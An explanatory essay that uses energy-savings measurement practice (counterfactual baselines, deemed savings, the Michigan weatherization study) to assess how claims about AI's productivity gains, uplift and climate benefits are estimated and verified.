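# Verifying the real-world benefits and harms of AI: lessons from how energy savings are measured

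## What a counterfactual baseline is and how energy savings are measured

An energy saving is energy that a building, factory or household did not use. Meters record only the energy used, so they cannot measure a saving directly. Calculating one requires estimating how much energy the site would have used without the new boiler, insulation or control system, then subtracting what it did use. This estimate of expected use is called a counterfactual baseline. Measurement and verification is the planning, metering and analysis that engineers use to determine how much energy a project saved.

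Claims about the effects of AI also depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. An employer who reports that an AI assistant saves programmers five hours a week is comparing the time their work took with the time it would have taken without the assistant. An insurer who credits automated driving with fewer injuries needs an estimate of the injuries human drivers would have caused on the same roads. A biosecurity researcher who warns that a chatbot helps amateurs towards a weapon needs to know how far they would have got without it.

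Energy engineers have used written rules for estimating savings since the 1990s, but AI evaluators have few such rules for estimating AI's effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials of AI's effects on people and describes the evaluation of advanced AI as a domain with "virtually no established standards of best practice". The energy rules were not written for AI, and how well they apply to it is debatable.

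### Who maintains the energy rules

The main rulebook is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). The Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO), the nonprofit that now owns it, says in its brochure *Measurement and Verification of Energy and Water Savings* that the protocol arose because partners in energy projects in the mid-1990s could not agree on how to measure results, and the inconsistent methods made cheaper finance harder to get. A North American version appeared in 1996 and the first international edition in 1997. The US Department of Energy looked after the protocol in its early years, and a nonprofit took over in 2001. That nonprofit adopted the name EVO in 2003, according to its own history.

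Energy service companies were the first to use the protocol widely. They install equipment at a customer's site, often under a contract that ties their payment to the result, so what the customer pays depends on an estimate of energy not used. Utilities and government agencies now apply the protocol in their incentive programs, and building and factory managers use it to check their own sites. EVO also reports growing interest from financial institutions. The protocol is a framework that leaves the details to each project, so each project needs its own written measurement and verification plan. The plan must name the edition of the protocol it follows, and all the parties must approve it.

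The current edition, and the one on EVO's download page, is the 2022 *Core Concepts*. EVO reviews the text every five years. It opened the latest review in 2020 with a working draft for public comment and released the finished edition in March 2022, according to its *Activity Report*. The basic method did not change; EVO's current summary describes the savings calculation in nearly the same words as the 2018 text and the 2020 draft.

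### The savings equation

EVO's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) gives the general form:

Savings = (baseline-period energy − reporting-period energy) ± adjustments

The baseline period is a stretch of time that represents the site before the efficiency measure, EVO's term for any action meant to cut energy use. The reporting period is the stretch afterwards for which someone wants to know the savings. EVO says the baseline period should cover a full operating cycle, from the highest energy use to the lowest, and should fall immediately before the owner committed to the project, since older data may describe a site that had already changed. The length of a cycle depends on the equipment. EVO's companion guide, *M&V Issues and Examples*, gives the examples of a whole building, which typically needs a year of monthly data because of the weather, and a factory's compressed-air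 system, for which one week may be enough if production follows a weekly pattern. The reporting period should also cover at least one normal cycle, and whoever sets its length should consider how long the equipment will last and whether its savings are likely to fade.

The measurement boundary is the line around the equipment or site whose energy use is counted. It can enclose a single motor or an entire campus. Effects on energy use outside the boundary are called interactive effects. For example, efficient lamps give off less heat, so a building needs less air conditioning in summer and more heating in winter. A boundary drawn around the lighting circuit leaves out both changes. Engineers have to estimate such effects or explain in the plan why they are small enough to ignore.

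The 2020 working draft of EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts* defines an independent variable as something that engineers expect to change routinely and that measurably affects energy use, such as the weather or production volume. A static factor, such as floor area or the number of weekly production shifts, also affects energy use, but nobody expects it to change. This expectation determines the type of adjustment. More output and an extra shift may raise the electricity bill in much the same way, but a change in output leads to a routine adjustment, which the plan provides for in advance, while an extra shift is a non-routine event and needs its own calculation.

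Suppose an office building used 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the year before its owner installed a new cooling control system, and 900 MWh in the year after. The utility bills show a drop of 100. But the second year was hotter, and with the old controls the building would have used 1,050 MWh. The saving is therefore 150:

(1,000 − 900) + 50 = 150 MWh

The 1,050 usually comes from a small statistical model. Engineers take the baseline data and fit an equation that links energy use to the independent variables. Here the only variable might be cooling degree-days, a measure of how far and for how long outdoor temperatures stayed above a set threshold. Say the fitted equation is

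energy = 600 + 0.4 × degree-days

with 1,000 degree-days in the baseline year. They then put the reporting year's weather, 1,125 degree-days, into the same equation and read off 1,050 MWh. EVO calls this the adjusted baseline. It can move either way. Had the second year been cool enough to bring the old system's use down to 880 MWh, the same meter reading of 900 would mean that the new controls had wasted 20 MWh, even though the bill fell.

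The saving is a small difference between two large numbers, one measured and one estimated by a model, so a small error in the estimate can be a large share of the saving. If the model's estimate of 1,050 MWh is off by 3 percent, the error is about 32 MWh, or roughly a fifth of the saving.

The same arithmetic can be applied to working time. Suppose a support team spent 1,000 hours on customer requests before it had an AI assistant and 900 hours afterwards, while the number of requests rose by 5 percent. If hours rise in step with requests, the team would have needed 1,050 hours without the assistant, so it saved 150. That assumption may not hold, because the requests may also have become harder or the team more experienced, and a manager who records only the two totals cannot tell.

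### Avoided energy and normalized savings

The 150 MWh in the example is avoided energy, which is the saving under the actual conditions of the reporting period. It is how much less energy the building used this year than it would have used without the controls, so it depends on this year's weather. In a milder summer, the reported saving would have been lower even if the controls had worked just as well.

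Normalized savings remove that dependence. Engineers pick a fixed set of conditions, often a typical weather year, and adjust both periods to it. They now need two models, the old one and a second that they fit to data from after the change. If the second comes out as 540 + 0.32 × degree-days, and a typical year has 900 degree-days, the two kinds of saving for the same building look like this:

| Conditions | Old controls (MWh) | New controls (MWh) | Saving (MWh) |
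|---|---|---|---|
| Actual hot year, 1,125 degree-days | 1,050 | 900 | 150 (avoided) |
| Typical year, 900 degree-days | 960 | 828 | 132 (normalized) |

Both figures are correct. The normalized one suits comparisons between projects because it states their savings under the same fixed conditions. However, EVO allows normalized savings only after a full cycle of reporting-period data, because the second model can't be fitted without it. A rarer variant, backcasting, adjusts the later data to baseline conditions instead, which makes sense when the later data are richer than the baseline data.

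Reports on AI at work seldom seem to specify whether a time saving reflects the conditions during measurement or has been adjusted to standard conditions, and it would be fair to ask for this. A time saving from one company in one busy month is like avoided energy, because both describe savings under the conditions that actually occurred. The figure may be accurate for that month but a poor guide to whether the tool beats a rival that someone else tried on easier work. Comparing the two tools requires estimating their savings for the same mix of tasks, just as energy savings are compared using a typical weather year.

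### Four options and six principles

The protocol offers four ways to obtain the energy figures, and the U.S. Department of Energy uses the same four for federal projects.

- Option A isolates the system that the project changed, measures its most important parameter and estimates the rest, as when engineers meter the power that new lamps draw but take their hours of use from a schedule.
- Option B isolates the system in the same way but measures all the relevant parameters.
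- Option C works from the main utility meter for the whole building or site.
- Option D computes energy use with a simulation that engineers have calibrated to measured data, for cases such as new construction where no usable baseline exists.

Whichever option a project adopts, its measurement and verification must follow six principles: accuracy, completeness, conservativeness, consistency, relevance and transparency. Completeness means considering all of a project's effects, and consistency means that results from different projects, professionals and periods should be comparable. Relevance means that the figures must come from current measurements at the project's site, and that effort should go first to whatever is most important or least well known. Transparency means disclosing enough about the data, assumptions and methods for an outside reviewer to follow the work. On EVO's current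 web page, it also covers conflicts of interest.

EVO asks for reports that are as accurate as the project's value can justify and that normally cost little relative to the money saved. At 100 dollars per MWh, the building above avoids 15,000 dollars of electricity in its hot year, so spending 10,000 dollars on metering would make little sense. Cheaper methods are legitimate, but anyone who relies more on estimates has to be more cautious about the result. According to the companion guide, a savings calculation may be unnecessary when there is little doubt about the outcome or nobody else to convince, but it is still advisable to check that the equipment works.

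Under the conservative principle in the 2018 text, people making judgments about uncertain quantities should estimate savings so that they are "not overstated". This protects the customer, who pays for savings that nobody can see, from the contractor, who usually knows more about the equipment and gains from a high estimate. EVO's current web page, *Principles of M&V*, uses softer wording and says that savings should be neither over- nor understated. However, EVO's *Adherence with IPMVP* shows that the 2022 edition keeps conservativeness among its six principles, and the web page still calls for savings estimates that are "reasonable and conservative". The softer wording has some merit, because systematically low estimates can prevent a good project from going ahead, but it gives less guidance to someone choosing between two defensible assumptions.

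For AI, a rule against overstatement would need to treat benefits and harms differently, because the cautious estimate is a low one for hours saved but a high one for the help a model gives a would-be attacker.

### Uplift

The AI counterpart of an energy saving is uplift, the change in what people can do that access to an AI system causes. An uplift study compares people who have access with people who do not, usually in a trial that assigns them to groups at random. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, describes the common design in safety testing, in which one group works with AI tools and a control group has basic internet access but no AI.

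*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several conflicting senses of "uplift". The research organization RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to the ways bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

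The measured effect depends on the comparison chosen. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public tools, such as ordinary internet search, already make possible. If 10 percent of people complete a task unaided, 30 percent with a search engine and 45 percent with an AI model, the model adds 35 percentage points compared with unaided work, but at most 15 by the framework's definition. The 35-point figure is accurate, but it includes gains that a search engine would also have produced. Similarly, the raw 100 MWh in the energy example includes the weather's effect, which makes the controls look less effective than they were.

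*Principles and Guidelines* avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word presupposes an improvement. It prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. "Savings" has the same problem as "uplift", since the energy equation can also give a negative number. The paper recommends a fixed form for claims that would remove most of the ambiguity, whichever term is used. Each claim would state who the people were and what they did, what access they received, how large the effect was, what it was compared with, and over what period.

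### Where the counterfactual comes from

Nobody can observe the same building or person both with and without an intervention at the same time. Evaluators usually estimate the unobserved case from data on that building or person at an earlier time, a comparison group, or a model.

Energy engineers mostly use a building's own past energy use as the baseline. This has the great advantage of comparing the building with itself, but the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime are counted in the result unless someone adjusts for them. When a measure is easy to switch off, as new control logic is, engineers can reduce this problem by metering with the measure on and then immediately with it off. If conditions match, they need no adjustment. An employer can also switch off an AI assistant, but the staff will not return to their earlier state as a thermostat does, because they may have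 learned from the tool or lost practice.

A calibrated simulation can supply the whole baseline, as in Option D. More often, a model only adjusts an earlier measurement to new conditions. The degree-day equation did this, so the 1,050 MWh came partly from past measurements and partly from a model. The approach works because weather and output explain much of a typical building's energy use, and engineers can measure both. Few variables predict human work as dependably as degree-days predict energy use. Practice, motivation and the difficulty of the task all affect how fast someone writes a program, and an employer rarely has good data on any of them.

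This is the main reason to prefer a comparison group when studying people. If people are randomly assigned to use the AI system, practice and motivation should be about equal in both groups, even if nobody has measured them. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that the word "baseline" often causes confusion, because some researchers use it for an earlier measurement of the same participants and others for a control group without AI. It argues that an earlier measurement cannot replace a randomized control group. By that standard, much routine energy verification would not be adequate evidence of cause, and it has to be defended using the physics of buildings.

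Comparison groups are only reliable if the control group goes without the thing being tested, and this is getting harder to ensure for AI. A building without new insulation won't acquire any by accident, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in, and participants in a control group can use a commercial chatbot at home.

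## Claims built on estimates: standard savings values and self-reported time saved

Many energy programs pay for savings that nobody has metered. A utility that hands out 100,000 efficient lamps cannot put a meter on each one, so it credits every lamp with the same standard saving and multiplies by the number of lamps. Energy evaluators call the result deemed savings. Some of the best-known figures for AI's benefits are calculated the same way, from an estimated saving per employee or per task.

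### Reference manuals and standard values

The standard values come from technical reference manuals, often public databases or spreadsheets that list a saving for each type of device. US states and regions had about 28 of these manuals in 2019, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidebook for Energy Efficiency Evaluation, Measurement, and Verification* (2019). Some entries are a fixed saving per device, while others are formulas with some of the values already filled in. The numbers may come from earlier evaluations, computer simulations or engineering calculations.

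For lamps, the formula might be

annual saving = number of lamps × (old wattage − new wattage) × hours of use per year

Suppose the manual assumes that a 9-watt lamp replaces a 60-watt one and is on for 1,000 hours a year. Each lamp then saves 51 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, and 100,000 lamps save 5,100 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Regulators have good reasons to accept such a figure. At 15 cents per kWh, a lamp saves less than 8 dollars a year, so metering it would cost more than the saving is worth. The parties also agree on the value in advance, which removes some of the uncertainty from planning a program. Differences between households tend to cancel out. One family may use its lamp for 600 hours and another for 1,400, but the total is still right if the average is right. EPA therefore recommends the method for simple, well-defined measures whose average operation is well known. It advises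 against using the method for custom projects and for combinations of measures with complex interactions.

If the manual's average is wrong, adding more lamps won't correct the error. Some people leave the new lamp in a drawer, put it in a hallway where it is rarely on, or use it to replace a lamp that was already fairly efficient. If households install 85 percent of the lamps and use them for 800 hours, and the old lamps averaged 45 watts, the saving is 85,000 × 36 watts × 800 hours, or about 2,450 MWh. That is less than half the claim, even though no input was off by more than a quarter.

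EPA's procedure checks the first of these inputs. Evaluators survey customers or visit a statistical sample of sites to confirm that the devices are there, then recalculate the savings with the verified number. In the example, this would lower the claim to 4,335 MWh but leave most of the error, because counting lamps doesn't show how long they are on or what they replaced. For those inputs, EPA relies on the quality of the manual. It wants the values developed and vetted by independent third parties, the assumptions made public, and the manual reviewed at least every three years. Even so, measured savings in efficiency programs have often fallen short of claimed savings.

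### Minutes that users report

The UK government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, produced a widely quoted figure of this type. The trial ran for three months in late 2024, with 20,000 licences across 12 public bodies (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Towards the end, 7,115 users estimated in a survey how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". The analysts used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

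Capping the top answer at an hour was cautious, but the scale had no option for lost time, so a user whom Copilot slowed down could only report a saving of roughly zero. The trial also had no comparison group. Respondents may not have been typical of licence holders. Only 2 percent of respondents had not used Copilot, whereas the usage data show that about 20 percent of licence holders were inactive in a given month. If active users saved 26 minutes and inactive ones nothing, the average per licence would be about 21 minutes.

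The Government Digital Service itself warned that the savings were self-reported and that it could not identify how staff had spent the time saved. Later statements about the experiment left those warnings out. In the written statement *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), a minister told MPs that the experiment had used "a robust methodology". Microsoft converted 26 minutes a day into nearly two weeks per person per year and promised a significant boost "when scaled across the public workforce". But many public employees are nurses, police officers or teachers, who do much less of the desk work the figure is based on. EPA requires an adjustment when a manual uses a value from another region, and applying a value from one occupation to another seems to need at least as much care.

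One of the participating ministries ran a more detailed evaluation of its own 1,000 licences. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept diaries for a week, and 300 of them, 82 percent of whom had volunteered for the pilot, supplied usable ones. For each task they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without, whether they used the output, and whether they would normally have done the task at all. If they threw the output away, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts replaced the saving with a loss equal to the time spent. The corrections changed the results a great deal:

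| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After correcting for unused output | After also correcting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
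| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the averages for all task types by the number of tasks gives roughly 1,400 hours saved before the corrections and 600 after. The second correction treats every extra task as worthless, though some were presumably useful, but the conservative principle in energy measurement favors underestimating savings over overestimating them. The corrected total is about 24 minutes per respondent per working day. This is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, but that survey made neither correction, and both figures depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

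The Department for Business and Trade also observed six people working with Copilot and five without, and marked their work blind. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for the others, and their summaries were better. They were slower at data analysis (25 minutes compared with 20.5) and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a time saving for that task. They made slides almost 8 minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. EPA counts a reduction in electricity use as efficiency only if the customer still gets at least the same level of service, and the time saved on slides would not count under that rule. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the department treated them as supplementary. It found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity,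 though it had collected little data on the question.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group, surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. After adjusting for job, grade, demographics and enthusiasm for AI, the department's economists estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is the best designed of the three evaluations, but the answers were still self-reported, nobody had collected data before the trial, and staff had obtained licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues. The lower figure may reflect the better method or a different workforce.

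Newer surveys give a similar average. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a February 2026 paper, reports a 3.8 percent cut in working time among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or about 18 minutes of an eight-hour day. It puts the reduction across the whole workforce, including non-users, at 1.4 percent. About half of the users reported almost no change, while a minority saved more than 20 percent and a few lost time. A standard savings value works for lamps because lamps are much alike, but time saved with AI varies so much that the average describes few users. A company whose staff resemble the half with almost no change would greatly overestimate its savings if it used the average.

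There is also evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. In the experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. They predicted that a task would take 43 seconds with AI, and it took 86. People who had just used AI were more likely to believe in the speedup than people who had worked alone. The tasks were short and participants made their estimates in advance, so the size of the error won't carry over to office work. Still, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found in an earlier trial that software developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. These results make it hard to conclude much from surveys such as *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), which found that about 95 percent of developers perceived a productivity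 gain but also warned of optimism bias.

### Time estimated by a model

Asking an AI model for the estimate avoids the user's hopes and memory, and costs very little. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) did this for 100,000 conversations with the company's model, Claude. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. The time saving is

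1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut this by about 80 percent. The times with and without AI are both estimates, whereas an energy engineer calculating savings at least has a meter reading for one of the two energy figures.

The estimated saving depends heavily on what the user does after the chat ends, which the chat doesn't record. An 80 percent saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes of work. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and fixing the answer, the saving falls to 58 percent. If the task would also have taken only 75 minutes unaided, it falls to 49 percent. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases a loss of time.

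Anthropic checked Claude's estimates against 1,000 software tasks whose actual times developers had tracked. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result for Claude, which saw only a title and a short description of each task. But rank correlation measures only whether the estimates put tasks in the right order, so doubling every estimate would greatly overstate the savings without changing the correlation. Claude did tend to overestimate, especially on short tasks. The check also covered only one occupation and only the time tasks take without AI.

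Anthropic then scaled the figures up to the US economy, weighting each task by its share of working time and each occupation by its share of wages. It estimated that if everyone adopted current models over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. In January 2026 Anthropic revised the calculation to account for tasks at which Claude fails, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using success rates from its chat service and 1.0 using those from the interface that businesses mostly use. Leaving out failures had inflated the original estimate by half or more. The correction is itself an estimate, because Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

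METR tried a similar method on its own staff. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. The transcripts came from seven employees who used Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. Dividing these estimates by the time each person actively spent gave time savings factors between about 1.5 and 13.

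The author calls these factors a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People use the agent for tasks where they expect it to help, and the measurement boundary excludes the rest of the day, which the transcripts don't cover. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four more in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done, not four. People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In one small sample, such work made up 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. Counting that time as saved is like crediting a lamp program with savings for an efficient lamp in a cupboard that used to have no light.

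METR had only 34 human estimates to check the judge against. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. That is precise enough to tell a threefold speedup from a hundredfold one, but not precise enough for setting a budget.

### Emissions that AI is supposed to avoid

The largest claims of this kind concern the climate. Technology companies and consultants have often said that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces the figure to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which gives no detailed calculation and refers to the firm's experience with clients. Outsiders cannot check any of the inputs, whereas a lamp program can at least show which lamp and hours of use it assumed. Researchers and journalists still repeated the number as evidence.

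According to the same paper, a sound estimate of avoided emissions must define a scenario without the AI system, account systematically for the consequences of using the system, and allow for rebound, the extra consumption that follows when something becomes cheaper or easier. Standards for such calculations exist, including one from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, checked the evidence cited for prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Only 26 percent cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. In its press release for the study, *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels counts 154 statements, including some from Google, Microsoft and the International Energy Agency, and calls 74 percent of them unproven. That seems to include every statement without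 an academic citation. This is a crude test, because a company could have metered a real saving and described it only on its website, and a published paper can be wrong.

Joshi also found, more damagingly, that most of the claimed benefits came from older, narrower kinds of machine learning, while the growth in data centers comes largely from generative AI such as chatbots. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. A commercial consultancy, GlobalData, reached a similar view, which makes it less likely that the result reflects selective searching by a campaign group. Gibson (2026), in *AI climate benefits struggle to compete with rising environmental footprint*, describes GlobalData's report, which credits predictive AI with measurable reductions in energy, agriculture and buildings but finds limited evidence for generative AI.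 Counting predictive AI's savings in favor of generative AI is like using a lamp program's savings to justify a new air conditioner.

Companies also point to falling energy use per query, but total energy use can still rise if the number of queries grows faster. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) calls for evidence that growing demand does not offset the efficiency gains. In a statement quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), Google conceded that "reducing emissions may be challenging" as it builds more AI into its products.

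The opposite claim, that AI makes climate change worse, also depends on a model. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and finds that AI raises net emissions unless climate policy becomes stricter. It counts the emissions from any economic growth that AI brings, which company claims usually omit. The result is a projection that depends on assumptions about how quickly AI's own energy becomes cleaner, but critics can inspect the inputs and test how changing them affects the result.

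### What correction by sampling would take

The best argument for estimates is that waiting for measurements can delay decisions. A ministry that has to decide whether to renew its licences can get results from a survey of 7,000 people within weeks, and if the first figure is wrong, a later sample can correct it. Lamp programs work this way, and AI programs could in principle do the same.

Evaluators would have to use the sample to measure the saving itself. Dashboards already record how many people open Copilot, which is equivalent to counting installed lamps. To measure the saving, evaluators would need to time comparable work with and without the tool, preferably with access randomly assigned, and grade the output for quality. They would need to sample from the full list of licence holders and follow up with those who don't reply, since enthusiasts are more likely to answer. They would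 also need a separate correction for each kind of task. In the diaries, the average ranged from a gain of 1.3 hours for drafting a document to a loss of 0.6 hours for scheduling, so a single correction would be wrong for nearly everything once the mix of work changed.

This does not require many people. If the time people take over a task has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, comparing two groups of 125 would give the average difference to within about 5 minutes. Two groups of six would leave an uncertainty of more than 20 minutes, nearly as large as the daily saving that the UK trial reported. A government with 20,000 licences to distribute could have found 250 people. The Department for Business and Trade gave out about 30 percent of its licences at random to make the users more representative, but it did not follow up an equivalent group of staff who had missed out.

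Randomized trials are becoming more expensive because people give up more by working without AI, so correcting these estimates gets harder with delay. METR turned to transcripts for this reason. It lists comparing its transcript method with a randomized trial as future work, so for now nobody knows how much to reduce such estimates.

Someone must also be required to use the updated value. In energy programs, the regulator can require it, although under EPA's guidebook it generally applies only to later installations and doesn't change completed evaluations. No regulator maintains a manual of AI time savings, and a vendor has little reason to replace a favorable estimate. Even if a regulator did, a review every three years would be too slow. Microsoft added new functions to Copilot during the three-month UK trial, and the evaluators left them out, so the 26-minute estimate was already based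 on an older version of the product when the government published it in June 2025.

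## Claimed and measured savings in energy-efficiency programs

Regulators can correct a savings estimate only if someone measures the actual saving. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) cites a 2012 survey in which 81 percent of US states with significant efficiency programs based their savings figures on engineering estimates made in advance. Economists have since compared many such estimates with energy bills. They report a realization rate, which is the measured saving divided by the claimed saving. Most of the programs they studied had a rate of 60 percent or less.

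### The Michigan experiment

The best-known comparison of claimed and measured savings is for the Weatherization Assistance Program, a US federal program that has insulated and repaired the homes of more than 7 million low-income households for free since 1976. Before work starts, an auditor inspects the home and enters its features into software called the National Energy Audit Tool (NEAT), which projects the savings from each possible measure. The program pays only for energy measures that should save at least a dollar for every dollar spent. In Michigan, where Fowlie and colleagues tested the projections, contractors insulated the attic in 85 percent of homes, sealed air leaks in 76 percent and replaced the furnace in 34 percent. The average job cost about 5,150 dollars.

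Comparing weatherized homes with other homes could have been misleading, because someone who has lost a job and expects to spend more time at home may push harder for a place and will also use more heat. The economists could not assign places at random either, because they had no right to refuse eligible households a federal benefit. Instead, they randomly picked about a quarter of the 34,161 households that appeared eligible and paid a canvassing firm to urge them to apply. The firm made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, most of them automated, and helped people with the paperwork. The other households could still apply on their own. Even with this effort, about 6 percent of the encouraged households took part, compared with less than 1 percent of the others.

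The economists then compared the energy bills of everyone in the encouraged group with those of everyone else, whether or not they had taken part. Suppose encouragement raises participation by 5 percentage points and lowers the group's average energy use by 1 percent. If only the additional participants changed their energy use, they must have cut it by an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 percent. This reasoning fails if encouragement also affects energy use in some other way, for example by making people more careful with their heating. The economists looked for such a change among encouraged households that had not taken part and found none.

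Their actual estimate was also a reduction of about 20 percent, or 17 million British thermal units (about 5 MWh) a year. NEAT had projected savings of 56 million, more than 60 percent of what these homes would otherwise have used, so the realization rate was about 30 percent. The estimate is imprecise because dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the group average by 20. The standard error implies a reduction of roughly 4 to 36 percent. But even the top of that range is less than 60 percent of the projected savings, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

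The savings were worth about 2,350 dollars per home over 16 years, discounted at 6 percent a year, while the work cost about 4,600 dollars. A household that paid for the work itself would have earned a return of −2.3 percent a year, compared with the almost 12 percent implied by NEAT's projections. For society as a whole, the return was −7.8 percent. This counts the benefit of lower emissions but excludes savings on the part of each bill that pays for pipes and power lines, because other customers must cover those costs when one household uses less.

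Published figures for this experiment differ. In their 2015 working paper, Fowlie and colleagues reported that projected savings were about 2.5 times actual savings and that the return to society was −9.5 percent. In the 2018 version, projected savings are more than three times actual savings. The realization rate is 30 percent when measured in energy but 36 percent when measured in money, because electricity savings came closer to the projections and electricity costs more per unit of energy than gas. Later papers often quote 38 percent.

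### The case against the Michigan study

ACEEE, a group that promotes energy efficiency, responded within days. In its *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015), Martin Kushler objected that the economists had studied one low-income program in part of one state, but that their press release had extended the result to home efficiency in general. The study also covered unusual years, when agencies had to spend federal stimulus money quickly and had taken on many inexperienced workers. Fowlie agreed about the scope, telling the Washington Post, "I would not feel comfortable generalizing from our study in Michigan."

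The economists were less persuaded by the argument about the stimulus years. They found that three of four common efficiency upgrades cost less in Michigan than in a Wisconsin program open to households of any income, and the fourth cost about the same. They also found no relationship between a contractor's experience in the program and the realization rate, though they called their measure of experience imperfect.

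The Department of Energy argued that the costs should not include health and safety work, such as removing asbestos or fixing faulty wiring, since nobody expects it to save energy. This is a fair point, but such work made up only about a fifth of spending in Michigan. Without it, the cost would have been roughly $3,700 per home, still well above the $2,350 of savings.

The value of better health, comfort and safety matters more. Kushler cited a Department of Energy evaluation that put these benefits at 3,466 dollars per home. Adding that to the measured energy savings gives about 5,800 dollars, which is more than the work cost, so the case for the program depends heavily on whether the evaluation's estimate is right. Fowlie and colleagues doubted such estimates. They traced another one, which credited each job with nearly 5,000 dollars from fewer deaths, to a survey question about whether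 anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The analysts who produced that estimate had used a series of assumptions to convert the answers into death rates. Other researchers had documented higher radon and formaldehyde levels in weatherized homes, but the analysts left out the health costs of these increases.

That dispute doesn't affect the realization rate, which compares projected energy savings with measured ones. Objections to the sample are more relevant. Pacific Standard's *Weatherization Is Not a Government Conspiracy to Steal Your Money* suggested that the campaign had drawn in households the program would not normally have chosen, since agencies look for homes with big energy bills. A second comparison by the economists helps answer this objection. Among applicants to five agencies, most of them outside the experiment, they compared weatherized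 homes with homes that had not yet been weatherized or never were. Energy use fell by only 8 to 10 percent, half the experimental estimate. If the campaign had recruited people with unusually little to gain, ordinary participants should have saved more. However, the second comparison was not randomized, and the economists suspected that errors in the agencies' records had made the savings look smaller.

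The sample was also less informative than its size suggests. Green Building Advisor's *Is Weatherization Cost-Effective?* complained that the 2015 paper did not report how many weatherized houses it covered. Steven Nadel, ACEEE's executive director, said the experiment included 436, which he considered too few for useful statistics. He overstated the problem, because the result is statistically significant, but the small number explains why the estimate is so imprecise.

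NRDC's *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* relayed a different objection, that agencies use NEAT to decide which measures come first, not to quantify savings. A tool can rank measures correctly even if all its projections are too high. But the program also required each measure's projected savings to cover its cost, and that test is reliable only if the projections are accurate.

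### Other households and California's schools

Illinois runs the same federal program with different audit software. In *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021) studied more than 9,800 Illinois homes that the program served between 2009 and 2016. They trained a machine-learning model on energy bills from before the work, weather, and details of each house and household, then used it to predict how much energy each home would have used without the work. The audit software had projected average savings of 29 percent, but measured savings were 15 percent, a realization rate of about 51 percent.

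The study was not an experiment, and all the households had chosen to apply. But the timing of the work depended mostly on a queue, with waits from under 20 days to more than a year, so homes still waiting were a reasonable guide to how much energy the others would have used without the work. The model's predictions also closely matched actual energy use in the year before the work.

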